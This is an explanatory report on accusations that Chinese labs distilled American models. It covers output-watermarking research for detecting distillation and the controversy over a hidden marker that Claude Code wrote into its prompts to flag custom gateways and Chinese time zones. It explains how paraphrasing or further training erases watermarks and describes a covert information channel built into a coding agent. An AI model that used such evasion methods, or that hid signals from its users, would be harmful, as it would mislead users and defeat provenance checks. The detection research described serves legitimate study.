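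Traffic that passes through cloud platforms is hard to trace. The joint advisory recommends that these platforms compare activity with model providers and routers, but Amazon has promised not to pass on customers' prompts and outputs. Amazon could instead search the traffic for a pattern that Anthropic supplies and act on any matching accounts.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a proxy's address as a lab's and two others copy the entry, the three entries may look like independent findings. A shared record would need to include the name of the company that observed the activity and the reasons for its conclusion.

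### What outsiders can check

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available". The post gives totals, kinds of evidence and an approximate prompt, but no address, timestamp or account record that would let someone else repeat the attribution. In September, it published domains and a server address for the dating-app studio it had caught, but no such details for the seven labs.

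OpenAI's September post cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. The company told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That is a fair concern, since resellers could use a detailed account to avoid detection. An outside auditor could still examine the records in confidence and publish a judgement.

The joint advisory adds the authority of three agencies, but it is unclear how much of their evidence came from the AI companies. Its entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and abilities that these two labs allegedly copied, but they include no accounts or sample prompts.

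Some of those entries also look wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have meant a later version and given the wrong end date. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot could have used it without an account or a proxy.

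These problems don't undermine the companies' server logs, but they make it harder to treat the advisory as independent confirmation.

The numbers are also weak evidence of how much distillation helped. The agencies infer from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication that distillation is central to the labs' development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's wider AI sector. Not every exchange is a training example, either. Zhipu used most of the exchanges in one ten-day count to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these labs harvested, but its report gives no figures for those gains.

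The accused companies have said little publicly to help settle the matter. According to Belanger, Alibaba had not commented on the accusations by 6 July. But it had banned its employees from using Claude Code for work, citing the hidden marker. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's claims but reported no answer. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

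### Bans, lawsuits and sanctions

A provider can close an account on fairly modest evidence, because it has to convince only itself and doesn't need to know which lab is behind the traffic. Payment with a stolen card or a close match with a known reseller's accounts may be enough. An identity check gives an honest customer a chance to keep the account.

A claim for breach of contract requires much more. The provider would have to show that a particular company agreed to its terms, directly or through someone acting for the company, and then broke them. American civil courts usually require proof that this is more likely than not. The defendant could demand to see the evidence, including detection methods that the provider would prefer to keep secret.

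Resellers make it difficult to bring a claim for breach of terms. If SenseTime bought transcripts from a vendor, it may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms for those conversations. The vendor or the original account holder might be liable instead, but either could have used a false name and a virtual card.

In the MiniMax case, Anthropic would need to prove who controlled the shell company. It has published no evidence of ownership. It infers the purpose of the company's proxy service from the models on offer, which are all Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But any reseller might offer only those models, because people in China can buy Chinese models directly.

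The US government can punish a foreign company without winning a contract case by putting it on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company's activities threaten national security or foreign policy interests. Those facts can come from classified intelligence, so the public may never see them.

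Diplomatic concerns can prevent action against a company even when there is evidence against it. A committee of government agencies judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off on listing it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) thinks action against specific companies would deter distillation better than general restrictions, but doubts that the administration will risk its relations with China.

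### Where US measures stand

In April 2026, the White House accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to distill American models. A memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International. The US government offered to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren points out that exploring measures does not commit the government to taking them.

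Fortune reported in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. That month the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba is challenging the listing. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Fable and Mythos models because it feared Chinese military intelligence could use them. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone in response, and announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation of those models, but only because they stopped all other use too.

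The joint advisory of 8 September names six Chinese companies and recommends defences to American ones, but it imposes no penalty on the six. On 20 November, OpenAI was still asking Congress to pass a law against distillation and tighten export controls.

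## Can marks in a model's output show that another model was trained on it?

A provider that suspects a lab of distillation can also test the lab's finished model. The test doesn't depend on whether the lab got its training data through a reseller, a shell company or a data vendor. If the provider hides a pattern in all of its model's output, and training carries some of that pattern into the lab's model, the provider can look for it in the output of the lab's model.

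Such a pattern is called an output watermark. The date marker in Claude Code only had to pass through a gateway unchanged, but an output watermark has to remain detectable after a student model is trained on the teacher's answers along with other data. Several kinds of watermark have done so in experiments, mostly in small students trained almost entirely on marked text. No provider is publicly known to have used one to show that a competitor copied its model.

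### A watermark made of word choices

One common design favours some words over others according to a secret key. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, build on a version that works like this:

1. The provider chooses a secret key.
2. Before the model picks each token, a hash function combines the key with the previous two tokens and labels half of the vocabulary green.
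3. The provider raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model picks a token as usual.
4. To test a text later, the provider recalculates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" next, and only "so" is green. Adding 2 to its score multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent. After a different pair of tokens, "thus" might be green instead, so a reader would not notice a consistent preference. If one token has a probability of 99.9 percent, as the answer to a simple sum might, the same boost to other tokens lowers that to 99.3 percent at worst.

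Text written without the key should be about half green. In 200 tokens, the provider would expect 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If it counts 140, the result is

$$z = \frac{140 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 5.7$$

standard deviations above the average. Unmarked text would score this high about once in 100 million tries.

### How the mark gets into a student

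If the teacher often wrote "so" after a particular pair of tokens because "so" was green there, a student trained on its answers learns to prefer "so" there too, even without the key. Chang and colleagues credit Sander and colleagues with showing this for language models in 2024. Researchers call such text "radioactive" because it leaves a trace in models trained on it.

The trace is much fainter in the student than in the teacher's text, so the test needs more tokens. Xu and colleagues give the student the beginnings of many answers, let it choose the next token of each, and calculate

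$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

where n is the number of tokens and g is the green share. The result is an upper limit on how often a model that had never trained on marked text would score this high by luck. Suppose 53 percent of a student's tokens are green:

| Tokens tested | Green tokens | Upper limit on p |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 1,000 | 530 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 0.000000015 |

The smaller test proves nothing, while the larger one would mislead the provider at most once in about 66 million tries.

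This kind of test has an advantage over comparing two models' styles, which may be similar because both models were trained on the same websites. If a model wasn't trained on the marked output, its writing has no connection with the secret random key used to make the marks.

### Favouring words that students will learn

Boosting green tokens makes the teacher worse, because it sometimes picks an unsuitable word. Xu and colleagues try to get a stronger trace for the same damage by using a small "proxy" model to stand in for the unknown student. Their method changes each token's score in proportion to

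$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(G_t - L)$$

where q_t is the probability the proxy gives the token, G_t is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. With L at 0.5, three possible next words would get these changes, before the provider multiplies them by a chosen strength:

| Word | Green? | Proxy's probability | Ordinary boost | Change under the new method |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
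| so | Yes | 0.4 | +1 | +0.2 |
| then | No | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 |
| whence | Yes | 0.001 | +1 | +0.0005 |

The ordinary marking method boosts an unlikely word such as "whence" as much as a plausible one such as "so". The new method barely boosts unlikely words and concentrates on plausible ones, which a model trained on the output is more likely to pick up.

Xu and colleagues tested this on school maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher. They trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the tester saw only the student's text, and the student came from a different model family than the proxy. The new method detected 55 percent of the marked students without a false alarm, compared with 24 percent for the ordinary green list. With only 100 unmarked students, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high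 as 3 percent and still produce no false alarms.

At the strengths used in this comparison, the teachers solved only 66 or 67 percent of the problems. Few customers would accept that, so Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers to suspicious requests. The student's training data might then mix marked and unmarked text, and they found that the trace weakens as the marked share shrinks.

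### Why a detection rate means little alone

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, hide an arbitrary association in the teacher model's reasoning. A second model rewrites 10 percent of the answers to include an equation linking a secret trigger to a secret target, such as "zorblat = 417". The provider later asks the student model a question containing the trigger and checks whether the response contains the target.

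Ma and colleagues compared this with older methods, including one from 2022 that replaces certain words with chosen synonyms. They ran each test 100 times on a student trained on marked answers and 100 times on a model that had not been distilled. These are the results for one student, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Detected, 5 queries | False alarms, 5 queries | Detected, 20 queries | False alarms, 20 queries |
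| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Synonym replacement | 94% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Green list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct insertion of a message | 77% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Trace rewriting | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2% |

With five queries, the synonym method detects 94 percent of distilled models, but it also flags about three quarters of models that were not distilled. If 10 of 100 tested models were distilled, it would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 68 of the other 90. Only 12 percent of the flagged models would be distilled, which is little better than the 10 percent expected from picking models at random. More queries make the test worse, because at 20 queries it flags every model. One likely reason for the false positives is that ordinary models often use the chosen synonyms anyway.

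The green list's zeros slightly understate what it can detect, since a faint statistical trace needs far more text than five or 20 answers. With a different student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it detected 88 percent of cases at 20 queries. Trace rewriting's results also varied between students. With Llama-3.2-3B, it detected only 55 percent of cases at five queries, but 99 percent at 20.

The false-alarm figures for trace rewriting come from 100 trials that varied the questions put to the undistilled model, so they are weak evidence of how other innocent models would respond. An accidental match is unlikely if the target is strange enough, but the provider would still want to test the target on many unrelated models before accusing anyone.

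After the rewriting, the teacher got 91 percent of the maths problems right, up from 89 percent. The same DeepSeek teacher fell to 67 percent in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, although the two tests were not identical. However, the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, is far larger than the teacher and could correct its mistakes. A provider marking its best model would have no better model to do the rewriting. Customers would also find a meaningless equation in some answers unless the provider hid the reasoning, in which case distillers might never receive the mark.

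### Habits as marks

A provider can also give its model a recognisable habit. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell the teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B, to end its answers with a follow-up question about the user's situation. They trained 63 small student models from three families on various versions of its answers, then questioned the students without a system prompt. Another model, which agreed closely with human raters, judged whether each answer showed the habit.

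| Student | Trained on ordinary answers | Habit requested in every answer | Habit requested in about a fifth |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 0.0% | 80.9% | 15.5% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.7% | 73.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen, 0.8 billion | 1.7% | 41.1% | 16.0% |

The percentages are shares of the students' answers, not shares of students detected. The teacher asked follow-up questions in 91 percent of its answers when told to do so every time, and in 18 percent of answers in the mixed set. OLMo therefore asked them more often than its teacher did, which Yang and colleagues could not fully explain.

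The habit can also be a remark instead of a question. In another version, the teacher put phrases such as "In practice, this works best when..." in about a fifth of its answers. The students picked this up too, but only in 7 to 12 percent of theirs.

Unlike a green list, a habit such as asking follow-up questions has no secret key, so the provider can't calculate how often a model that wasn't trained on its outputs would show it. Yang and colleagues started from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, because a finished assistant may already ask follow-up questions. In practice, the suspected model would be a finished assistant, so to accuse its maker, a provider would need a much rarer habit or an earlier version of the same model for comparison.

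Twenty people chatted with marked and unmarked versions and rated them about equally, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The fake tools described in Claude Code's leaked source could have left a similar mark in a student model.

### Ranking one key among a thousand

Chang and colleagues used watermarks that avoid the loss of quality a green list causes. Normally a model draws its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. In their default scheme, the secret key determines the draw without changing those probabilities. If "so" and "thus" each have a 50 percent chance, each still turns up about half the time, but someone with the key can check whether the draws followed it.

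The watermark leaves a trace in the student that is hard to see by counting tokens, so their test works differently:

1. The provider has the teacher answer a set of questions under the real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used with customers.
2. For each set of answers, it calculates how the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to shift to make those answers more likely.
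3. It does the same for about 1,900 answers from the suspect.
4. It removes the part of each shift that any text on the subject would cause, and measures how closely the suspect's remaining shift lines up with each key's.
5. It ranks the real key among the decoys.

If the suspect never trained on the marked text, the real key is one of 1,000 random keys and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. If 12 decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. This control is simple and convincing because anything the suspect shares with the teacher for innocent reasons should raise the decoys' scores as much as the real key's.

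The experiments covered 1,200 student models from 24 model designs, with up to 8.2 billion parameters, all taught maths by the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the new test detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one previous token and 45 percent when it depended on three. The older token-counting test detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent in the same two cases. Many of the students that the new test missed had learned little maths.

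The test works best when the provider knows what the lab was trying to copy. With the easier watermark and a 1 percent false alarm rate, it detected every student model when the questions were like those in the training data, 14 percent when they were simpler school problems, and 5 percent when they were requests for code. With ordinary chat it detected 1 percent, which is no better than chance. A negative result on chat therefore can't show whether the lab copied Claude's coding ability.

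Detection also depends on how much of the training data is marked. With the harder watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the examples were marked, but it detected more than 90 percent of student models when 75 percent were. A lab that mixes answers from several teacher models with its own data might unintentionally stay below the detectable level.

Outsiders would need proof that the provider chose the key before examining the suspect model. When a thousand keys are tested on a model, one always ranks first, so a provider that could choose its "real" key afterwards could produce a match with any model.

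### What weakens a mark

Paraphrasing weakens marks that depend on exact words, because the new wording no longer follows the key. Chang and colleagues found that rewriting the teacher's answers before training hides the trace in the student's text. Marks in the meaning survive paraphrasing better. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing made their hidden association easier to detect and made the student worse at maths, though they assumed that the distiller didn't know the association. Yang and colleagues tested paraphrasing the questions put to the teacher, but not its answers. This cut the share of its answers containing a follow-up question from 91 to 60 percent.

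Further training can make a mark undetectable, and most labs do a lot of further training for ordinary reasons. When Chang and colleagues trained their student models a second time on unmarked reasoning examples, detection fell from 100 percent to 1 percent at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Reinforcement learning on maths, logic or instruction-following changed the weights much less and left the mark detectable.

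The trace was still in the students' weights after the second round of training. A different test, which used the weights, caught 82 percent of the same students. This test could help against labs that publish their models' weights, as many Chinese labs do. But it also used the exact answers that the student had trained on. A provider might have those answers if it had linked the accounts to the lab and kept their conversations, but it would have trouble identifying those answers if the lab had bought transcripts from a vendor.

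Some distillation would leave no watermark. When a lab asks Claude to grade a student model's attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, the student learns from the grades, not from Claude's wording. None of these four studies tested that kind of training.

A match would also not show how the lab got the text. It might have used fraudulent accounts, bought logs from a reseller, or collected answers that customers had posted online. The experiments suggest that a few marked pages among millions would be too few to detect, but nobody has published a comparable test on a model the size of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's. A provider could narrow the possibilities by using a separate key for suspected accounts, so that a match on that key would point to text sent to those accounts.

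### Looking for distillation without a watermark

Outsiders don't have a provider's key, so they look for other resemblances between models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and elsewhere, used two tests. One tried to get models to contradict themselves about who made them, starting with 50 prompts and automatically rewriting them to find versions that got past the models' training. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

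The results depend heavily on what counts as suspicious. DeepSeek-V3 falsely identified itself as another model or company in 25 percent of attempts, but the figure fell to 7 percent when Lee and colleagues counted only prompts that did not mention such names. The prompts had apparently suggested many of the wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues also found more identity mistakes in base models than in finished assistants, and interpreted this as a higher degree of distillation. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B misidentified itself in 29 percent of attempts, more often than DeepSeek-V3, while the finished version did so in 8 percent. But base models learn mostly from text, much of it from the web, which by then contained many ChatGPT conversations. Unintended training on those conversations would explain the pattern at least as well as deliberate distillation. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B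 misidentified itself in 21 percent of attempts and the finished version in none, so a developer can also train the mistakes away, and a model that identifies itself correctly may still be distilled.

Their other test had a model rate how closely answers resembled those of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, while Claude scored 3.74 and Llama 3.63. To check the measure, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, and its score rose with each round of training. This shows that distillation makes models more similar, but similar public data or similar instructions to human raters could also make them more similar.

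### When a model says it is Claude

A model introducing itself as Claude does not prove that its maker distilled Claude, though people often post screenshots of this as proof. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, 36 gave another model's name in answer to at least one prompt. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 called itself Claude in reply to "hi". But Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT once and DeepSeek another time, which by the same reasoning would prove that Anthropic had distilled those models.

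A simpler explanation is that people post chatbots' answers all over the web. A lab that collects web pages will pick up sentences such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" without sending Anthropic any requests. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* examines reports that Claude had called itself Qwen, and concludes that polluted training data was the likely cause, though some users may have reached Qwen through a reseller that advertised Claude.

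A model may identify as another model even if the names are removed from its training data. In an experiment described in *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and discarded every example that mentioned a model or a lab. Open models trained on the rest often began to identify as GPT or Claude. A model may therefore call itself Claude because it learned to write like Claude. This makes a wrong name somewhat stronger evidence that a model was trained on Claude's text, but no stronger evidence of where that text came from.

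More careful tests look beyond a model's answer to "who are you?". *STEMMA* (2026) uses indirect prompts because models usually answer the direct question adequately. Its results suggest that the identity a model gives under pressure may differ from the one it is supposed to have. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* compared Kimi K3's behaviour with Claude's. Kimi's default safety behaviour matched Claude's, but so did that of other leading Western models. Telling Kimi that it was Claude did not change its style. The paper suggests that any Claude material in Kimi's training had merged into its normal personality, but a model with no such material might also show no change.

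### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text and presents this as a transparency measure. It has signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which accompanies Article 50(2) of the AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 watermark their text from launch, and Anthropic has been adding the watermark to older models. The watermark applies worldwide, including in Claude Code, through the API and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. A reseller's customers would therefore receive watermarked text if the reseller really gave them Claude.

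Anthropic says the watermark is invisible, does not change the quality of the text, and remains when someone copies the text. Anthropic has not published details of the method, but Chang and colleagues group it with the watermarks that leave a model's probabilities unchanged.

Most people can't check text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI labs tightly control their detectors and keys. Someone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared, and someone with the key could forge the watermark.

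Anthropic warns that a detected mark does not prove Claude wrote a text, since a person may have written it and asked Claude only to proofread or translate it. The same problem would arise with a student model. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to clean up training data, and the cleaned text could carry the mark even if its ideas came from elsewhere. Short passages and heavily edited text may show no mark.

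Anthropic's explanation of the watermark does not mention distillation, but the company could use the watermark to detect it, since it holds the key and can query any public model. Chang and colleagues' method should work with any key-based watermark, though they tested it on four other schemes and not on Claude's. The detector in the private preview is probably unsuitable, because it checks whether Claude processed a particular text, and a student model's own writing would contain only a faint trace of the watermark.

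The watermark also came too late to test most of the known accusations. Every campaign that Anthropic has dated took place before August 2026, and Claude's text was probably unmarked before then. If the same labs trained on Claude's answers after that, their next models would be the first that Anthropic could test this way.

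## What are the privacy and trust objections, and how far do they hold?

Critics objected to the data the marker collected, to Anthropic's secrecy about it, and to its focus on people with links to China. The objection about data is fairly weak, because the marker collected very little. The objection about secrecy is much stronger, because Anthropic put undisclosed code into a program that can read a user's files and run commands. The objection about China is harder to judge. Anthropic had said publicly that it did not serve the country, but parts of the marker fit that policy better than they fit the marker's stated purpose.

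### What the marker collected

The marker's three bits could only place a user in one of eight groups. Picking out one person from a million would take about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Claude Code's requests contain far more sensitive material than the marker, including source code, error messages and whatever the user types. The most popular reply to the Reddit post that exposed the marker made a similar point. According to Agentpedia, the reply got over 1,300 upvotes and joked that alarmed readers should wait until they heard about DNS, which looks up web addresses and so reveals which sites people visit. Only 73 percent of votes on the post itself were positive, which is low for a popular post. Agentpedia attributes this to disagreement with the post's framing, but people also downvote posts for other reasons.

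The marker was less anonymous than one developer suggested in defending it as "functionally anonymous". It reached Anthropic in a request that also carried an account's credential, and the same prompt could contain the user's email address. If a company gateway forwarded an employee's own login, Anthropic could have linked the marker to a named person. A reseller's customer was harder to identify because the account belonged to the reseller.

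Putting the mark in the prompt also exposed it to more parties than ordinary telemetry would have. Every server that handled the prompt received the mark, and any server that logged prompts kept it. A gateway's operator already knew the gateway's hostname but might not have known that a user's computer was on Chinese time. Now that the code is public, anyone with those logs can read the marks. Penligent notes that Anthropic has never documented how its servers processed the marks or how long it kept the data.

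### Spyware, backdoor or fingerprinting?

| Label | Who used it | Usual meaning | Fit with the code |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Spyware | The first Reddit post | Software that secretly collects information about its user and sends it to someone else | Partial: the marker did this, but with two settings and not with files, messages or keystrokes |
| Backdoor | Alibaba and a Chinese government database | A hidden way around a system's access controls | Poor: the marker sent information out and let nobody in |
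| Covert route fingerprinting | Schmalbach | Secretly identifying the path that requests take | Good, with two qualifications |

Schmalbach thought the Reddit post was right about the mechanism but would not call it "proven spyware". His own label, "covert route fingerprinting", is the best of the three, although the marker recorded the type of server in the user's settings and could not confirm the route. "Fingerprinting" also usually means recognising a particular device, and three bits are too few for that.

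The security researcher Adnane Khan described the marker as "a covert information channel embedded in system prompts", according to Agentpedia. His description is more exact than any of the labels in the table.

Calling the date marker a backdoor affects how companies respond to it. A company that finds a backdoor has to assume that somebody may have used it, so it searches for intruders and stolen data. To deal with the date marker, a company can install a newer version of Claude Code and, if it is worried about its old logs, delete them.

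### Why people expect more from a coding agent

A coding agent such as Claude Code can read a project's files, install software, run commands and publish changes to the code. Thereallo argues that a client with this much access should be "boring", meaning that it should do only what its users expect. Most users can't check whether it does, because Claude Code's program files are very hard to read.

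Suppose a bank's security team reviews Claude Code before letting programmers use it. The team reads the documentation and release notes, then watches the network for unexpected connections. It would have missed the marker, which made no connection of its own, used no labelled field and did not appear in the release notes. After the discovery, the team would have to ask what else its review could miss. Thereallo argues more generally that such a discovery gives users less reason to believe anything else Anthropic says about privacy.

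Some developers replied that users of Claude Code had to trust Anthropic anyway. The program runs commands that arrive in the model's replies, subject to the user's permission settings, so a dishonest provider could have the model check the computer's time zone. This is true, but it is more important for a company to be candid when its users have to trust it this much.

The people who reverse-engineered the client also found nothing worse. This is some reassurance about the versions they examined, but an inspection for one hidden signal may easily miss another.

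Thereallo gives pi, an open-source coding agent, as an example of a boring client. One developer objected that pi depends on 132 software packages from 153 maintainers, any of whom could in principle slip in malicious code. Open source makes a hidden marker easier to find, but users still have to trust the maintainers.

Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) advises developers to record which versions of AI clients they use, review updates before installing them and inspect complete requests for odd Unicode characters. This inspection is best done with the base URL and time zone used at work, because a test on the default settings would not have revealed the marker.

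Belanger contrasts the marker with Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude to surveil Americans. The two differ greatly in scale, since surveillance of a population can involve people's messages and movements. The comparison is fairer as a criticism of Anthropic's openness, because the company had inspected its customers' settings without telling them.

### Did it punish ordinary developers?

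Thereallo argues that the marker mostly punished developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups, but this depends on what counts as punishment. The code checked everyone who used a custom base URL, including people with company gateways, local proxies and research projects. Most of those outside China probably sent the plain date line, which gave Anthropic no information about them. Others matched a list by accident or for an innocent reason. Nobody has shown that Anthropic acted against any of these developers because of the mark.

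### The focus on China

The Chinese technology writer 数字生命卡兹克 found the marker in his copy of Claude Code and decoded the list. In an article republished by the news site Huxiu on 1 July, he noted that many Chinese companies run internal gateways because they can't register a Claude account for every employee. The hidden list included several such companies. He compared the marker to a secret sign that someone with free access to your house draws on your front door for his accomplices. He also warned that if China was the target today, another country could be next.

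Other developers asked how Americans would have reacted if a Chinese program had secretly marked users in the United States. Many Americans would probably have called it spying, even if the company said it was fighting fraud. That is a good reason to judge the secrecy by the same standard in both cases.

Anthropic has a reasonable defense of the targeting. Its restrictions on China were public, and they depend on location and company ownership, not users' nationality or ethnicity. The labs it had accused of distillation were Chinese, and much of the known resale market serves customers in China. The list also included resellers' domains that would have matched wherever the customer lived, so a customer of proxyai.com in Germany would have sent the same curly apostrophe as one in China.

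Thariq Shihipar, explaining the marker for Anthropic, said it was meant to stop resale and distillation. Anthropic's terms forbid both everywhere, but none of the 11 keywords named an American or European competitor. The time zone test is particularly hard to explain, since it added little evidence of either practice. It makes more sense as a way to find people in mainland China, which is not the purpose Shihipar gave.

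The discovery also coincided with a wave of account bans in China. 数字生命卡兹克 wrote that Anthropic had banned almost all Claude users there, and that he had lost one of his two subscriptions. The timing does not show that the marker led to the bans. If he used that subscription through Anthropic's address, as subscribers normally do, the code would have written the plain line, without the marker.

### Alibaba's ban

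On 2 July, two days after the discovery, Alibaba announced in an internal notice that it would ban all staff from using Claude Code from 10 July. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quotes the notice, which cited "back-door risks" and added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software. Shen's report appeared in the South China Morning Post, which disclosed that Alibaba owns it. According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), Alibaba told employees to use Qoder, its own coding platform.

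Alibaba had grounds for concern, because the hidden list included alibaba-inc.com and one of the keywords was the name of Alibaba's service for running AI models. A large company may reasonably refuse to let a competitor's program classify its internal servers.

Alibaba also had other reasons to stop using Claude Code. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ban followed weeks of conflict over Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba had distilled Claude. According to Belanger, an anonymous source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms. The ban reduced that risk and moved thousands of programmers to Alibaba's own product.

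Anthropic's ownership rule already barred Alibaba from using Claude, so the ban made Alibaba's staff comply with a rule that Anthropic had been struggling to enforce.

### The Chinese warning and Anthropic's reply

On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned of a serious "backdoor" risk in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to the warning, Claude Code could send sensitive information, including users' locations and "identity-related identifiers", to remote servers without consent (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code*, 2026).

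The warning was right about consent and the versions, but it exaggerated what data the marker carried. Asia/Shanghai is a time zone setting for a country of 1.4 billion people, so it reveals very little about where someone is. The marker contained no name, account number or device identifier. The warning may refer to the email address that Claude Code can add next to the date, but the program gives that to the model as ordinary context, and the marker did not depend on it.

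The database's advice was more measured than the word "backdoor" suggests. It recommended that users uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code, and that organisations restrict development tools' network access and monitor traffic leaving their core networks. Anthropic had removed the marker by then.

Chow reports that Anthropic responded by saying people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code. That is a fair reply to a government agency advising people to upgrade a product that its maker does not offer there. But it does not address the complaint about secrecy, because the same code ran for people in Europe and the United States who had set a custom base URL, and many of them were authorised customers.

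### What European law requires

The strictest relevant rule is probably Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or gains "access to information already stored" there. The user must first receive "clear and comprehensive information" about the purpose. The rule has exceptions for transmitting a communication and for access that is "strictly necessary" to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

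The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019, in the cookie case Planet49, that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner who writes as That Privacy Guy (2026), relies on that judgment in a complaint about another Anthropic program. Recital 24 of the Directive, which explains the rule's purpose, mentions spyware and "hidden identifiers" and would allow such devices "only for legitimate purposes, with the knowledge of the users concerned".

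Claude Code had a good reason to read both settings, because it needs the base URL to know where to send a request and the time zone to work out the local date. Comparing the settings with hidden lists was a separate use that served Anthropic. That use is hard to call strictly necessary, because Claude Code worked without it in version 2.1.90 and again after Anthropic removed it.

The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, says in its Guidelines 2/2023 that the rule also covers information that software works out on a device and then sends over a network. Anthropic could still argue that it never gained access to the settings, because the comparison took place on the user's computer and only the result left it. The Board rejects this kind of argument, but its guidelines don't bind courts, and no court has applied them to the marker.

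The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, which would include a mark that Anthropic could link to someone's account or email address. A company needs a legal ground to use such information. Consent is one, but Anthropic did not ask for it. It would more likely rely on legitimate interests, for which it would have to meet three conditions:

| Condition | For Anthropic | Against Anthropic |
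| :- | :- | :- |
| The company has a legitimate interest | The GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention as one | Some entries on the list had no obvious link to fraud |
| The processing is necessary for it | A gateway can delete signals that it recognises | Anthropic had other methods, and by its own account better ones |
| People's interests and rights do not outweigh it | The marker took only three bits | Users did not know about it and could not object |

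Even if Anthropic met all three conditions, it would still have to tell people why it was using their information and which interest it was relying on, though it would not have to publish its list of domains. A legitimate interest under the GDPR does not replace the consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires.

### What users had agreed to

One developer argued that users had already accepted the marker through Anthropic's privacy policy. The passage he quoted covers information about "third-party applications, services, and content you integrate or interact with" and about the technology on the user's devices. A gateway is arguably a third-party service, and a time zone is a setting on a device.

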